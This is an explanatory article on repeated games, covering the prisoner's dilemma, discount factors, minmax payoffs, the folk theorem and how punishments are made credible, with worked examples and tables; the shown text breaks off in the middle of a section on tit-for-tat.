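# Threats, efficient outcomes and multiple equilibria in repeated games

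## Repeated games, efficient payoffs and punishment

In a repeated game, the same players play over many rounds, and each can see what the others did in earlier rounds and respond to it. Economists use repeated games to model price cartels, trade agreements and shared pastures. In the 1960s a group of game theorists wrote a series of reports on repeated games for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. People who would cheat each other in a single encounter may deal honestly if they expect to meet again, because by cheating they could lose the benefits of future dealings.

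Most people find it obvious that the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation, but the formal version of this idea has some less obvious consequences. Among patient players, the threat can sustain an efficient arrangement, and it can just as well sustain a wasteful or lopsided one. When the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, so an observer may never learn that it existed.

### One round

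The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. The example here is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

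The payoff numbers stand for everything a player cares about. If they were sums of money, a rational player might well cooperate out of concern for the other player, according to *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey accompanying that year's economics prize.

Defecting always gives a player a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating. The payoff is 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if the other defects. In a single round, then, both players defect. This is the stage game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by switching while the others keep theirs. Both players would prefer the payoffs (2, 2), which they would get if both cooperated.

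### Many rounds

When a game repeats, a player's choice can depend on the past. The history is the record of everything the players have done so far, and a strategy specifies an action after every possible history. The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of rounds. Each round of the dilemma can end in four ways, so a strategy for the first three rounds must specify an action in 21 cases (the opening move, 4 histories of one round and 16 of two rounds). With two actions to choose from in each case, there are more than two million possible strategies.

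Three simple strategies illustrate most of the theory. A player using grim trigger cooperates until anyone defects, then defects forever. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies the other player's last action. Under the repayment strategy, a player who defects must then cooperate for one round while the other player defects, after which both cooperate again. If the defector refuses, the repayment starts over.

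To compare plans, a player needs some way to add up payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 now, and a payoff of 2 in the round after that is worth 1.62. The same number can stand for the chance that play continues: if each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the relationship lasts ten rounds on average. The average payoff is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 - δ:

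average payoff = (1 - δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where u₀ is the payoff in the opening round, u₁ in the next, and so on. The factor 1 - δ puts the total back on the scale of one round, as Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, explains to students at MIT. A player who gets 2 in every round has an average payoff of 2, whatever the discount factor.

A continuation payoff is a player's average payoff from a given point in the game onward. The average payoff from any round onward equals (1 - δ) times the payoff in that round plus δ times the continuation payoff after it. Suppose a player defects against grim trigger at δ = 0.9. The defector gets 3 in that round, but the other player then defects in every later round, so the defector's best continuation payoff is 0. Defecting is therefore worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate.

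All this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Rubinstein (1979) points out in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* that if both players know which round will be the last, they treat it as a single game, and in the prisoner's dilemma they both defect. A threat to punish in that round then has no force, because they would defect anyway. So nothing deters defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rubinstein grants that an infinite horizon is unrealistic and defends it as an approximation. A constant chance of continuing also avoids the problem, since no round is certain to be the last.

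### Which payoffs are possible

Each pair of payoffs can be drawn as a point, with the first player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second player's on the vertical axis. The four outcomes of the dilemma give the points (2, 2), (3, -1), (-1, 3) and (0, 0). The players can reach any weighted average of these by varying what they do from round to round, or by basing their choices on a coin toss that both can see. The feasible set is therefore a filled-in diamond with the four points as its corners and its long axis running from (-1, 3) to (3, -1). Two patient players who take turns exploiting each other end up close to its centre, (1, 1).

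A player would not accept every feasible point. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the dilemma it is 0 for each player, because the worst the other can do is defect, and the best reply to defection is to defect. In other games the punishers may need to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they differ. Manea notes that if an opponent must choose a definite side and the player anticipates the choice, the opponent cannot hold the player below 1. An opponent who tosses the coin can hold that player to 0.

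Payoffs are individually rational if they give every player at least the minmax payoff. No Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can give anyone less, because a player who knows the other's strategy can play a best response in each round and get at least that much. In the dilemma, a player can guarantee this by always defecting. Individual rationality removes the two tips of the diamond where one player gets less than 0, leaving a region with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3).

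Payoffs are Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. These payoffs form the Pareto frontier, which here consists of the two upper sides of the diamond, from (-1, 3) through (2, 2) to (3, -1). Both end points are efficient, even though one player does badly at each. At (3, -1), the second player gets less than under permanent mutual defection, but every other feasible point gives the first player less than 3. Efficient payoffs also need not have the largest total, since the payoffs add up to 4 at (2, 2) but only 2 at (3, -1).

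No equilibrium can have average payoffs of (3, -1) or (-1, 3), because each gives one player less than their minmax. Some less extreme but still unequal payoffs on the efficient frontier are possible. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides between mutual cooperation and the second player cooperating alone. The average payoffs are then (2.5, 0.5), which is efficient. The second player gets more than 0, so a patient second player would rather accept these terms than provoke defection forever.

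### Threats and punishments

In a repeated game, a punishment is continuation play that is worse for a player because that player deviated from what the strategies prescribe. A threat is the part of a strategy that prescribes the punishment. Players carry out a threat only after a deviation. The actions that occur when nobody deviates make up the equilibrium path, and everything else in the strategies is off the path. For example, two sufficiently patient players who both use grim trigger cooperate in every round, so the permanent defection that deters them from deviating never occurs.

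Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gains by deviating, given what the others plan to do, so it can rest on threats that no sensible person would carry out. *War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), gives an example. Rowena can divide evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin can accept the division or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If Colin announces that he will punish forever after the first greedy division, a patient Rowena divides evenly, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if Rowena kept dividing greedily anyway, Colin would lose 1 in every round by carrying out his threat.

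Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this kind of threat. It requires that no player gain by changing strategy alone after any history, including histories that nobody expects, so players would carry out their threats. The strategies in Aumann's example do not meet this requirement. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are patient, because once both are set to defect forever, a player who goes back to cooperating alone gets -1 instead of 0.

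A player may be willing to carry out a punishment even if it hurts them too. Under grim trigger, the wronged player's payoff also drops from 2 a round to 0, so both players would be better off if they could agree to forget the defection. Under the repayment strategy, the wronged player gets 3 during the repayment round, more than the 2 from cooperation, while the defector gets -1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats like grim trigger may be implausible even in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, since players who can talk again after a defection may decide to call off the punishment.

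### The folk theorem

The central result about repeated games is the folk theorem. Informally, if the players are patient enough, any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are the average payoffs of some equilibrium of the repeated game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this covers every feasible payoff pair that gives both players more than 0. These pairs include full cooperation at (2, 2), an unequal split at (2.5, 0.5), inefficient turn-taking near (1, 1), and an outcome that gives each player only 0.1. Permanent mutual defection, which gives each player exactly 0, is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

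The folk theorem got its name because the idea was widely known among game theorists before anyone had published a proof. Several of them believed in the 1950s that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough, and the idea appears in Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook. According to Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, Aumann gave the first formal definition of the infinitely repeated game in 1959, along with a result that also covers joint deviations by groups of players. The basic theorem, which covers deviations by single players, concerns Nash equilibrium, so its threats may not be credible.

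Much of the later work went into making the threats credible. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971), players respond to any deviation by going back to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever. No player gains by departing from that alone, so the threat is credible, although Friedman wrote only of Nash equilibrium. This punishment is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection already holds each player to the minmax payoff of 0. In other games, players can punish a deviator more severely than any stage-game equilibrium would. For instance, firms that have secretly agreed to limit output can flood the market and drive profits down to zero for a while. Friedman's punishment is then too mild to support all the payoffs that the folk theorem covers.

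Aumann and Shapley (1994), in *Long-Term Competition*, closed that gap for players who do not discount the future. They had proved the result by 1976, as Rubinstein did independently, and they wrote with lasting rivalry between nations in mind. Real players do discount, but Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, found that the result nearly always carries over if players are patient enough. The subgame-perfect version holds for two players without further conditions as δ approaches 1. It can fail in special cases when there are three or more players, so they added a condition on the feasible set that rules these cases out.

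Rasmusen (1992) observes that the content of the folk theorem depends on how one defines "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", and on how one calculates the payoffs of an infinite game. Aumann, in his lecture, described repetition as an enforcement mechanism. Sorin, more carefully, says that repetition enables cooperation, in the sense that efficient payoffs are among the equilibrium payoffs. He says that enforcing cooperation would mean eliminating the other equilibria, which is a different and harder problem. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect payoffs of (2, 2) rather than 0.1 each.

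The theorem leaves two questions open for an agent that seeks efficient play. The first is whether the agent must be willing to punish. If it always cooperates, the other player has an incentive to defect in every round, which gives payoffs of (3, -1). This outcome is efficient, but the cooperator loses 1 per round. Can the agent get a better efficient payoff without threatening to punish, and would it have to be willing to carry out the threat? The second question is what the agent's play reveals about its intent. Two grim triggers would produce a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation, but so would two players of tit-for-tat, two who rely on repayment, or two who would never defect. Could an observer tell which pair is playing, even after more rounds of mutual cooperation?

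## How large a threat must be

An agent can make cooperation the better choice for the other player only if its later play depends on what that player does now, and the resulting difference in that player's later payoffs outweighs the extra 1 from defecting. How large that difference must be depends mainly on how patient the other player is.

### The incentive condition

Consider a player who thinks about deviating once and then going back to the prescribed strategy. Let g be the most the player can gain in this round by deviating. Let v be the player's continuation payoff after complying, and w the continuation payoff after deviating. The average payoff gives this round a weight of 1 - δ and everything after it a weight of δ, so the deviation does not pay if

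(1 - δ) × g ≤ δ × (v - w)

The left side is the temptation and the right side is the threat. For a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the condition must hold for every player after every history.

Players could also plan something more elaborate, such as defecting three times before cooperating again. *Repeated Games*, a lecture handout from the London School of Economics, proves that checking single deviations is enough. Suppose a plan with a finite number of deviations leaves the player better off. If the last deviation pays by itself, it is a profitable single deviation. If it does not, the player can drop it and keep the gain, and the same reasoning applies to the deviation before it, and so on until one pays.

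For plans with infinitely many deviations, the proof relies on discounting. Payoffs in the distant future are worth so little now that a player who stops deviating after some late round keeps at least half the gain. Without discounting, the principle can fail. Suppose a person gets 1 for choosing A infinitely often and 0 otherwise. A person who always chooses B gets 0 and cannot gain by changing any one choice, although always choosing A would give 1.

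### Why some threat is necessary

If a deviation does not change later play, v and w are equal. The right side of the condition is then 0, so the condition holds only if the player cannot gain by deviating in the current round. If this is true of every player in every round, each round's play is a stage-game equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection forever. Every efficient payoff pair requires at least one player to cooperate in each round, and cooperating always yields 1 less than defecting in that round, so none of these pairs can be equilibrium payoffs without a threat.

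A threat in this sense need not look hostile. One could equally describe the gap between v and w as a reward for cooperating that a defector does not get. The argument also does not establish whether an agent that wants efficient play must itself be disposed to punish.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that, under certain assumptions, learning agents that predict only the others' next action and choose the best reply to it each round end up close to a stage-game equilibrium. Such agents ignore how the others will respond later, so threats cannot influence them.

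No threat is needed when the efficient outcome is already a stage-game equilibrium. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) describes a coordination game in which each player names a number between 0 and 1. If they all name the same number, each gets that amount, and otherwise they all get 0. Everyone does best if they all name 1, and a player who expects the others to name 1 has no reason to name anything else, since they would get 0. The players might still settle on 0.3, which is also an equilibrium.

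### Severity and length in the prisoner's dilemma

When both players cooperate in the running example, a defector gains 1 and the continuation payoff for complying is 2. The condition becomes

w ≤ 2 - (1 - δ)/δ

The other player cannot push w below the minmax payoff of 0, which limits the size of any threat. Setting w to 0 gives δ ≥ 1/3. If δ is lower, no threat can sustain mutual cooperation. If δ is the chance that play continues, the game lasts only one and a half rounds on average when δ = 1/3.

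Above 1/3, players can use milder punishments. The table gives the highest continuation payoff for a defector that still deters defection, the defector's continuation payoff under the repayment strategy, and the shortest phase of mutual defection that deters it if cooperation resumes afterwards.

| δ | Highest continuation payoff that deters | Continuation payoff under repayment | Shortest mutual defection that deters |
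|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Endless |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 1 round |
| 0.9 | 1.89 | 1.7 | 1 round |

At δ = 0.9, cutting the defector's continuation payoff from 2 to 1.89 per round is enough to deter defection. Grim trigger cuts it to 0, a drop eighteen times as large as required. A mild threat is enough because the loss continues for many rounds that the player cares about. A loss of 0.11 in every later round is worth about 1 now, the same as the gain from defecting. When players are more patient, the loss per round can be smaller because later rounds matter more to them.

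To find the shortest phase of mutual defection, note that each round of it costs the defector 2 compared with cooperation. A phase of T rounds therefore deters if

2 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.5, the player loses exactly 1 in present value from one round of punishment, so they have nothing to gain by defecting. At δ = 0.4, the player loses 0.8 from one round and 1.12 from two. At δ = 1/3, the total loss approaches 1 as the phase grows longer but never reaches it in a finite number of rounds, so the players have to defect forever. Manea uses the same kind of sum to set the length of punishment in a proof of the general folk theorem, where the loss per round is the drop to the deviator's minmax payoff.

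A punishment can be shorter if each round is more severe. Under the repayment strategy, the defector gets -1 instead of 2 in the next round, a loss of 3. One round of repayment is therefore enough at δ = 1/3, provided the defector goes through with it. The players can also use a lottery to decide whether to punish. At δ = 0.9, a 56% chance of one round of mutual defection is enough to deter defection.

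### Thresholds in other games

The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which players can sustain a given outcome. For mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, it has a simple formula:

critical δ = (lone defector's payoff - payoff from mutual cooperation) / (lone defector's payoff - payoff from mutual defection)

The formula gives very different thresholds for the textbook versions of the game. Benoît and Krishna's later survey, *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1999), uses a dilemma with two possible values for the lone defector's payoff.

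| Game | Lone defector | Both cooperate | Both defect | Critical δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| LSE handout | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Rasmusen | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Benoît and Krishna, lower temptation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Benoît and Krishna, higher temptation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3/5 |

Mutual defection pays 1 in the handout's game, so a defector has less to lose than in the running example. The lone cooperator's payoff also differs, at 0 instead of -1, but it does not appear in the formula because, as Rasmusen notes, a player cannot get that payoff by defecting alone. It does matter if the players rely on repayment, since the defector then has to accept it for a round.

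*Refundable Deposits* (2026) describes the stakes of any prisoner's dilemma with a single number, r. Rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and defecting alone gives 1. Mutual cooperation then gives r, which lies between 0 and 1, and the critical discount factor is 1 - r. The running example has r = 2/3.

*A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a sufficient condition for any game in which players punish by returning to a stage-game equilibrium forever. If M is the largest one-round gain any player can make by deviating, and m is the smallest loss per round that the punishment imposes on any player, a discount factor of at least M/(M + m) deters everyone. In the running example, this is 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3 again.

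Players must be more patient to sustain unequal arrangements. Under the coin toss that gives the players 2.5 and 0.5 on average, the second player still gains 1 by defecting but has only 0.5 per round to lose, so the critical discount factor rises to 2/3. If the players cooperate in just 5% of rounds, chosen by a public lottery, each gets 0.1 on average, and sustaining even this needs δ of at least 10/11. Payoffs close to the minmax are therefore equilibrium payoffs only for very patient players, because a player who gets little from an arrangement has little to lose by breaking it.

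People sometimes want a threat to be too weak to sustain cooperation. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models pairs of researchers who ask to review each other's conference papers and then give them inflated reviews. Grim trigger can sustain such a deal if δ is at least the payoff lost by doing the favour divided by the payoff gained from receiving it. Here δ combines time discounting with the chance that the relationship survives until the next conference. Writing a convincing inflated review used to take the most effort. Machine assistance makes it less work and so lowers the threshold, so pairs who could not sustain the deal before may now be able to. Conferences can raise the threshold by assigning papers partly at random, because fewer requests then succeed.

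### A known last round

These thresholds assume that there may always be another round. If the players know which round is last, they must play a stage-game equilibrium in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect in the last round and, as Rubinstein's argument showed, in every earlier round too. Rasmusen points out that this holds for Nash equilibrium as well as subgame-perfect equilibrium, so even threats that the players would not carry out cannot sustain cooperation.

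A game with an uncertain end is quite different from one with a known end, even if both are equally long on average. Suppose that one game lasts exactly eight rounds and another has a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round. After seven rounds, the first game has one round left, while the second, if it is still going, will last another eight rounds on average. But the chance of ending has to stay low enough. Rasmusen notes that the folk theorem no longer applies if this chance climbs towards certainty, as a person's risk of dying does, even though no round is ever sure to be the last.

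Benoît and Krishna give an example of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation can fail. The discount factor starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2 without reaching it. If a lone defector gets 5, the critical value is 3/5. The discount factor eventually falls below this, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, however slow the decline. If a lone defector gets 4, the critical value is 1/2, and the discount factor stays above it. If the decline is slow enough, every feasible and individually rational payoff pair is an equilibrium payoff.

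Cooperation can also survive a known last round if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) proves a folk theorem for long games with a fixed end. It mainly requires that each player get different payoffs in at least two of the stage game's equilibria. The players can then finish with an equilibrium that is better or worse for a given player, depending on what happened earlier.

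The LSE handout gives an example with two rounds and three actions. If both players choose C, they get 5 each, but either could get 6 by switching to E. Both choosing D is an equilibrium that gives them 4 each, and both choosing E is another that gives them 1 each. The players agree to choose C in the first round, then D if both kept to the agreement and E if not. Complying is worth 5 + 4δ and deviating is worth 6 + δ, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 1/3. The players still cannot get 5 each in the last round, because nothing deters them from switching to E.

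A longer game can end with several rounds of this kind, which makes the final threat as large as the players need. In their later survey, Benoît and Krishna show that this closing phase can have a fixed length, so it hardly affects average payoffs in a very long game. It stops cooperation from unravelling near the end. In earlier rounds, enough time remains to punish in the usual way.

Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that a weaker requirement is enough. Only one player needs two different equilibrium payoffs at the start, if the threat against that player can create two different payoffs for a second player, and so on until every player can be threatened. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, showed that Smith's strategies were not subgame-perfect,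 but proved the same result another way.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one stage-game equilibrium, so the final threat has to come from outside the game. Players could put down a deposit that they lose if they defect. According to *Refundable Deposits*, a game of two or three rounds is long enough for this to work in most prisoner's dilemmas. The deposit must be at least as large as the temptation in the last round, however patient the players are and however long they play. In the running example, it must be at least 1.

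*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) changes the assumptions about how players reason. Each player chooses a single probability of following grim trigger, which applies after every history. Two rounds are then enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium in the running example. But assuming a single probability rules out the plan that normally destroys cooperation, which is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

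Rubinstein has argued that people treat even short games with a known end as if they were endless. Benoît and Krishna find it odd to assume this of otherwise rational players who know they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly twenty times. They add that people typically behave differently near the end, which a model with no last round gives little reason to expect.

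## How the folk theorems make punishments credible

The incentive condition must hold after every history, including those after which a player has to punish someone. Punishing can reduce a player's payoff more than the deviation did, so the player may prefer to let the deviation pass. The proofs of the folk theorem differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

The credibility problem hardly arises in the running example, because endless mutual defection is an equilibrium and holds both players to their minmax payoff. The players can therefore use the credible threat of endless defection to sustain any payoffs that they could sustain with an empty threat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) conclude in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* that the Nash and subgame-perfect payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are the same at any given discount factor.

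Their 1986 article on the folk theorem contains a harder case. Two players each choose between a mild and a harsh action.

| | Second player is mild | Second player is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| **First player is mild** | 1, 1 | 0, -2 |
| **First player is harsh** | -2, 0 | -1, -1 |

Being mild always gives a player a higher payoff in a single round, so the only stage-game equilibrium is for both to be mild. A player can hold the other to the minmax payoff of 0 by being harsh, but gets -2 if the other is mild.

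The folk theorem covers payoffs of 0.1 each in this game. The players could produce them with a public lottery that tells both to be mild 55% of the time and both to be harsh 45% of the time. Nobody would choose this arrangement, but it is a good test of the theory because in the harsh rounds each player gains 1 by being mild instead, and the only action that punishes this hurts the punisher more than the target.

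### Endless minmaxing

In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, the players agree on a plan that gives the desired payoffs, and if one of them deviates, the others minmax that player forever. The players ignore simultaneous deviations, since an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. In the harsh-and-mild game, a deviator gains 1 and then loses 0.1 in every later round, so the threat deters deviation if δ is at least 10/11.

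After a deviation, the punisher would get -2 in every round by punishing but could get 1 by being mild, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

Aumann and Shapley, and Rubinstein, made the threat credible for players who do not discount the future. The others minmax a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. If a punisher shirks, the others minmax the shirker for long enough to make shirking unprofitable, and the same rule applies to anyone who shirks in that punishment or any later one. In the harsh-and-mild game, the original deviator must face 10 rounds of punishment. Enforcing those 10 rounds takes a threat of 219 rounds against a punisher who shirks, and enforcing those 219 takes a threat of 4,608.

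The punishments can grow like this forever only without discounting, because discounting makes distant rounds worth too little. At δ = 0.99, the chain of punishments fails at the second step. The deviator must be punished for 11 rounds, but no threat, not even minmaxing forever, would persuade the other player to accept -2 for that long. Fudenberg and Maskin show that each further step requires a higher δ and that the required δ approaches 1, so the method fails at every δ below 1.

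### Going back to a stage-game equilibrium

Friedman's punishment, a permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium, avoids the chain because each player is already making the best reply to the others and needs no further reason to punish. But in the harsh-and-mild game, the only stage-game equilibrium gives both players 1, the highest payoff in the table. Returning to it would reward a deviator, so Friedman's method cannot sustain payoffs of 0.1.

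Fudenberg and Maskin also use this kind of punishment to explain cooperation in games with a known last round. Suppose each player in the running example thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is committed to grim trigger. Anyone who defects first reveals that they are not committed, and both then defect until the end. With N rounds left and no discounting, defecting now is worth at most 3. Cooperating until the other defects is worth at least 0.01 × 2N - 0.99, because it earns 2 per round against a committed player and loses at most 1 in total against an uncommitted one. Cooperating is better if N is at least 200, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the players cooperate in at least 98% of them.

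However, the result depends on what kind of commitment the players suspect. By choosing a different kind, no matter how small its probability, the theorist can get any payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an infinitely repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible the required irrationality is.

### Two players who punish each other

For two players who discount the future, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the chain of punishments with a single mutual punishment. After any deviation, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the original plan. If either player deviates during this phase, the punishment restarts.

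Both players comply because they want the punishment to end. A player who deviates during it gets at most the minmax payoff in that round, since the other is still minmaxing, and then the phase starts over. The phase must be long enough to deter the original deviation, but short enough that a player's average payoff from its start, counting the return to the original plan, stays above the minmax payoff. If that average fell below the minmax payoff, the player would do better to ignore the agreement and take the minmax payoff forever. If the players are patient enough, some length satisfies both requirements.

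In the harsh-and-mild game, one round of punishment is enough if δ is at least 10/11, the same threshold as for the empty threat. Both players are harsh for a round, get -1 each, and go back to the lottery. At δ = 0.95, the continuation payoff at the start of this round is 0.045. A player who is mild instead gets 0 now and faces the same round again, for a continuation payoff of 0.043. This small difference makes the punishment credible, even though both players would be better off if they could agree to skip it.

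### Three or more players

With three players, there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once, and the folk theorem can then fail. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose heads or tails, and everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing opposite sides, so the minmax payoff is 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4, however patient they are, whereas the folk theorem would cover every payoff between 0 and 1.

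Whatever probabilities the players use, two of them must both choose heads at least half the time or both choose tails at least half the time. The third player can pick that side and match both of them with a probability of at least 1/4, so in every round someone can get 1/4 or more.

Now let a be the lowest payoff that any equilibrium gives. Since everyone always gets the same payoff, a player who takes 1/4 in this round can expect at least a afterwards. No equilibrium can give less than this deviation does, which means that

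a ≥ (1 - δ)/4 + δa

and so a is at least 1/4. The players get exactly 1/4 if each of them tosses a fair coin in every round, which is an equilibrium of the stage game. If they did not discount at all, they could sustain any payoff above 0, so the equilibrium payoffs jump when δ reaches 1.

Punishment fails here because all three players always receive the same payoff, so any reward for punishing a deviator would also go to the deviator. The feasible payoffs all lie on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases by requiring full dimensionality, which means the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid rather than a line or a flat sheet. The players can then adjust one person's payoff while leaving everyone else's unchanged.

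Under this condition, the strategies have three phases. The players follow the original plan until someone deviates. The others then minmax the deviator for long enough to wipe out the gain. After that, everyone moves permanently to a new arrangement that gives the deviator a little less than before and each punisher a small bonus. If anyone deviates during the punishment or afterwards, the others restart the process with that player as the target.

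The target complies because deviating gains nothing in that round and delays the return to better payoffs. A punisher complies because shirking would mean losing the bonus forever. Suppose minmaxing lowers a punisher's payoff by 5 per round for ten rounds, a total loss of at most 50. At δ = 0.999, a permanent bonus of 0.1 per round after the punishment is worth about 99 when discounted to the start of the punishment. As δ approaches 1, the loss never exceeds 50 while the value of the bonus grows without limit, so a sufficiently patient player always prefers to punish.

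Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that it is enough for no two players to have equivalent payoffs, which is a weaker condition than full dimensionality. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if they differ only in zero point and scale, so that both players rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way. Suppose three people divide a fixed sum in every round. Their feasible payoffs lie in a plane, because two shares determine the third, so full dimensionality fails. But no two of them rank the possible divisions the same way, so the weaker condition holds.

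The condition works because a subgame-perfect equilibrium only has to deter one deviator at a time, so the punishments need only distinguish between any two players. Abreu and colleagues prove that if no two players have equivalent payoffs, there is a separate final arrangement for each player, and each player does worse in their own than in anyone else's. After minmaxing a deviator, the players move to the deviator's arrangement. A punisher who shirks ends up in their own arrangement instead, which is worse for them.

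In this version, the length of the punishment is random. The others minmax the deviator for one round, and after each round a lottery decides whether to continue. The punishment is long enough to deter patient players if the average number of punishment rounds plus one, multiplied by the deviator's payoff per round in the final arrangement, exceeds the deviator's best possible payoff in one round. If the best one-round payoff is 10 and the final arrangement gives 2 per round, the punishment must last more than four rounds on average.

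Abreu and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary in games where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. They correct a small error in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, which did not cover target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

### One punishment path per player

Each player's punishment is the same whether they make a small deviation, make a large one or refuse to punish someone else. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, made this into a general method. He describes strategies as a set of paths, each an endless sequence of actions for all the players. One path is the initial plan, and each player has one punishment path. Whenever a player deviates from any path, including a punishment path, everyone starts that player's punishment path from the beginning.

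As long as players do not randomise, these simple strategies can sustain every outcome that more complicated ones can. Suppose the players in any subgame-perfect equilibrium change how they respond to a deviation, switching to the subgame-perfect equilibrium that is worst for the deviator. The deviator has no more reason to deviate than before, and the new punishment is credible because it is itself an equilibrium. The initial path and the payoffs stay the same. Abreu calls the set of worst punishments an optimal penal code.

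A worst punishment typically starts with a harsh phase and ends with a reward for compliance. Suppose a player's worst equilibrium payoff is w. The player's continuation payoff after the first round must also come from an equilibrium, so it cannot be lower than w. Since w is a weighted average of the first-round payoff and this continuation payoff, the first-round payoff cannot be higher than w. The better payoffs later give the player a reason to accept the harsh phase, because deviating would restart the punishment.

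The repayment strategy follows this pattern and gives the defector a continuation payoff of 3δ - 1. If the defector refuses to repay, they get 0 and the repayment starts over. Repaying is at least as good as refusing if 3δ - 1 ≥ 0, which again requires δ ≥ 1/3. The wronged player profits from the repayment and so has no reason to skip it.

More patient players can agree on longer punishments. At δ = 0.9, a defector would accept up to ten rounds of punishment, since ten rounds leave a continuation payoff of 0.05. An eleventh round would make that payoff negative, so the defector would rather defect forever.

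In their 1990 article, Fudenberg and Maskin use a lottery to hold a player to exactly the minmax payoff in a wider class of games. While the others minmax the target, the target has to take an action that pays less than the minmax payoff, and after each round there is some chance that better payoffs begin. The players set this chance so that the target's average payoff equals the minmax payoff. In the running example at δ = 0.9, the defector would cooperate while the other player defects, with a 5.6% chance after each round that mutual cooperation resumes. In general, the method requires that every player have an action that pays less than the minmax payoff while being minmaxed. It also requires that the point at which every player gets exactly the minmax payoff lie in the interior of the feasible set, so that the players can reward punishers without rewarding the target.

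### Why tit-for-tat is usually not credible

In the running example, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat when δ is at least 1/3, because neither gains by defecting. But this equilibrium is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3.

A player using tit-for-tat responds only to the other's last action, so there are four situations to check. Suppose one player has just defected alone. Under tit-for-tat, the wronged player defects in the next round while the original defector cooperates, and the two then take turns defecting forever. A player who defects first in this cycle gets an average payoff of (3 - δ)/(1 + δ), and one who cooperates first gets (3δ - 1)/(1 + δ). The table compares the payoffs from following tit-for-tat and from departing from it for one round.

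| What happened in the last round | Tit-for-tat prescribes | Payoff from following | Payoff from departing once | Following is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 2 | (3 - δ)/(1 + δ) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Only this player defected | Cooperate | (3δ - 1)/(1 + δ) | 0 | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | (3 - δ)/(1 + δ) | 2 | δ ≤ 1/3 |
| Both defected | Defect | 0 | (3δ - 1)/(1 + δ) | δ ≤ 1/3 |

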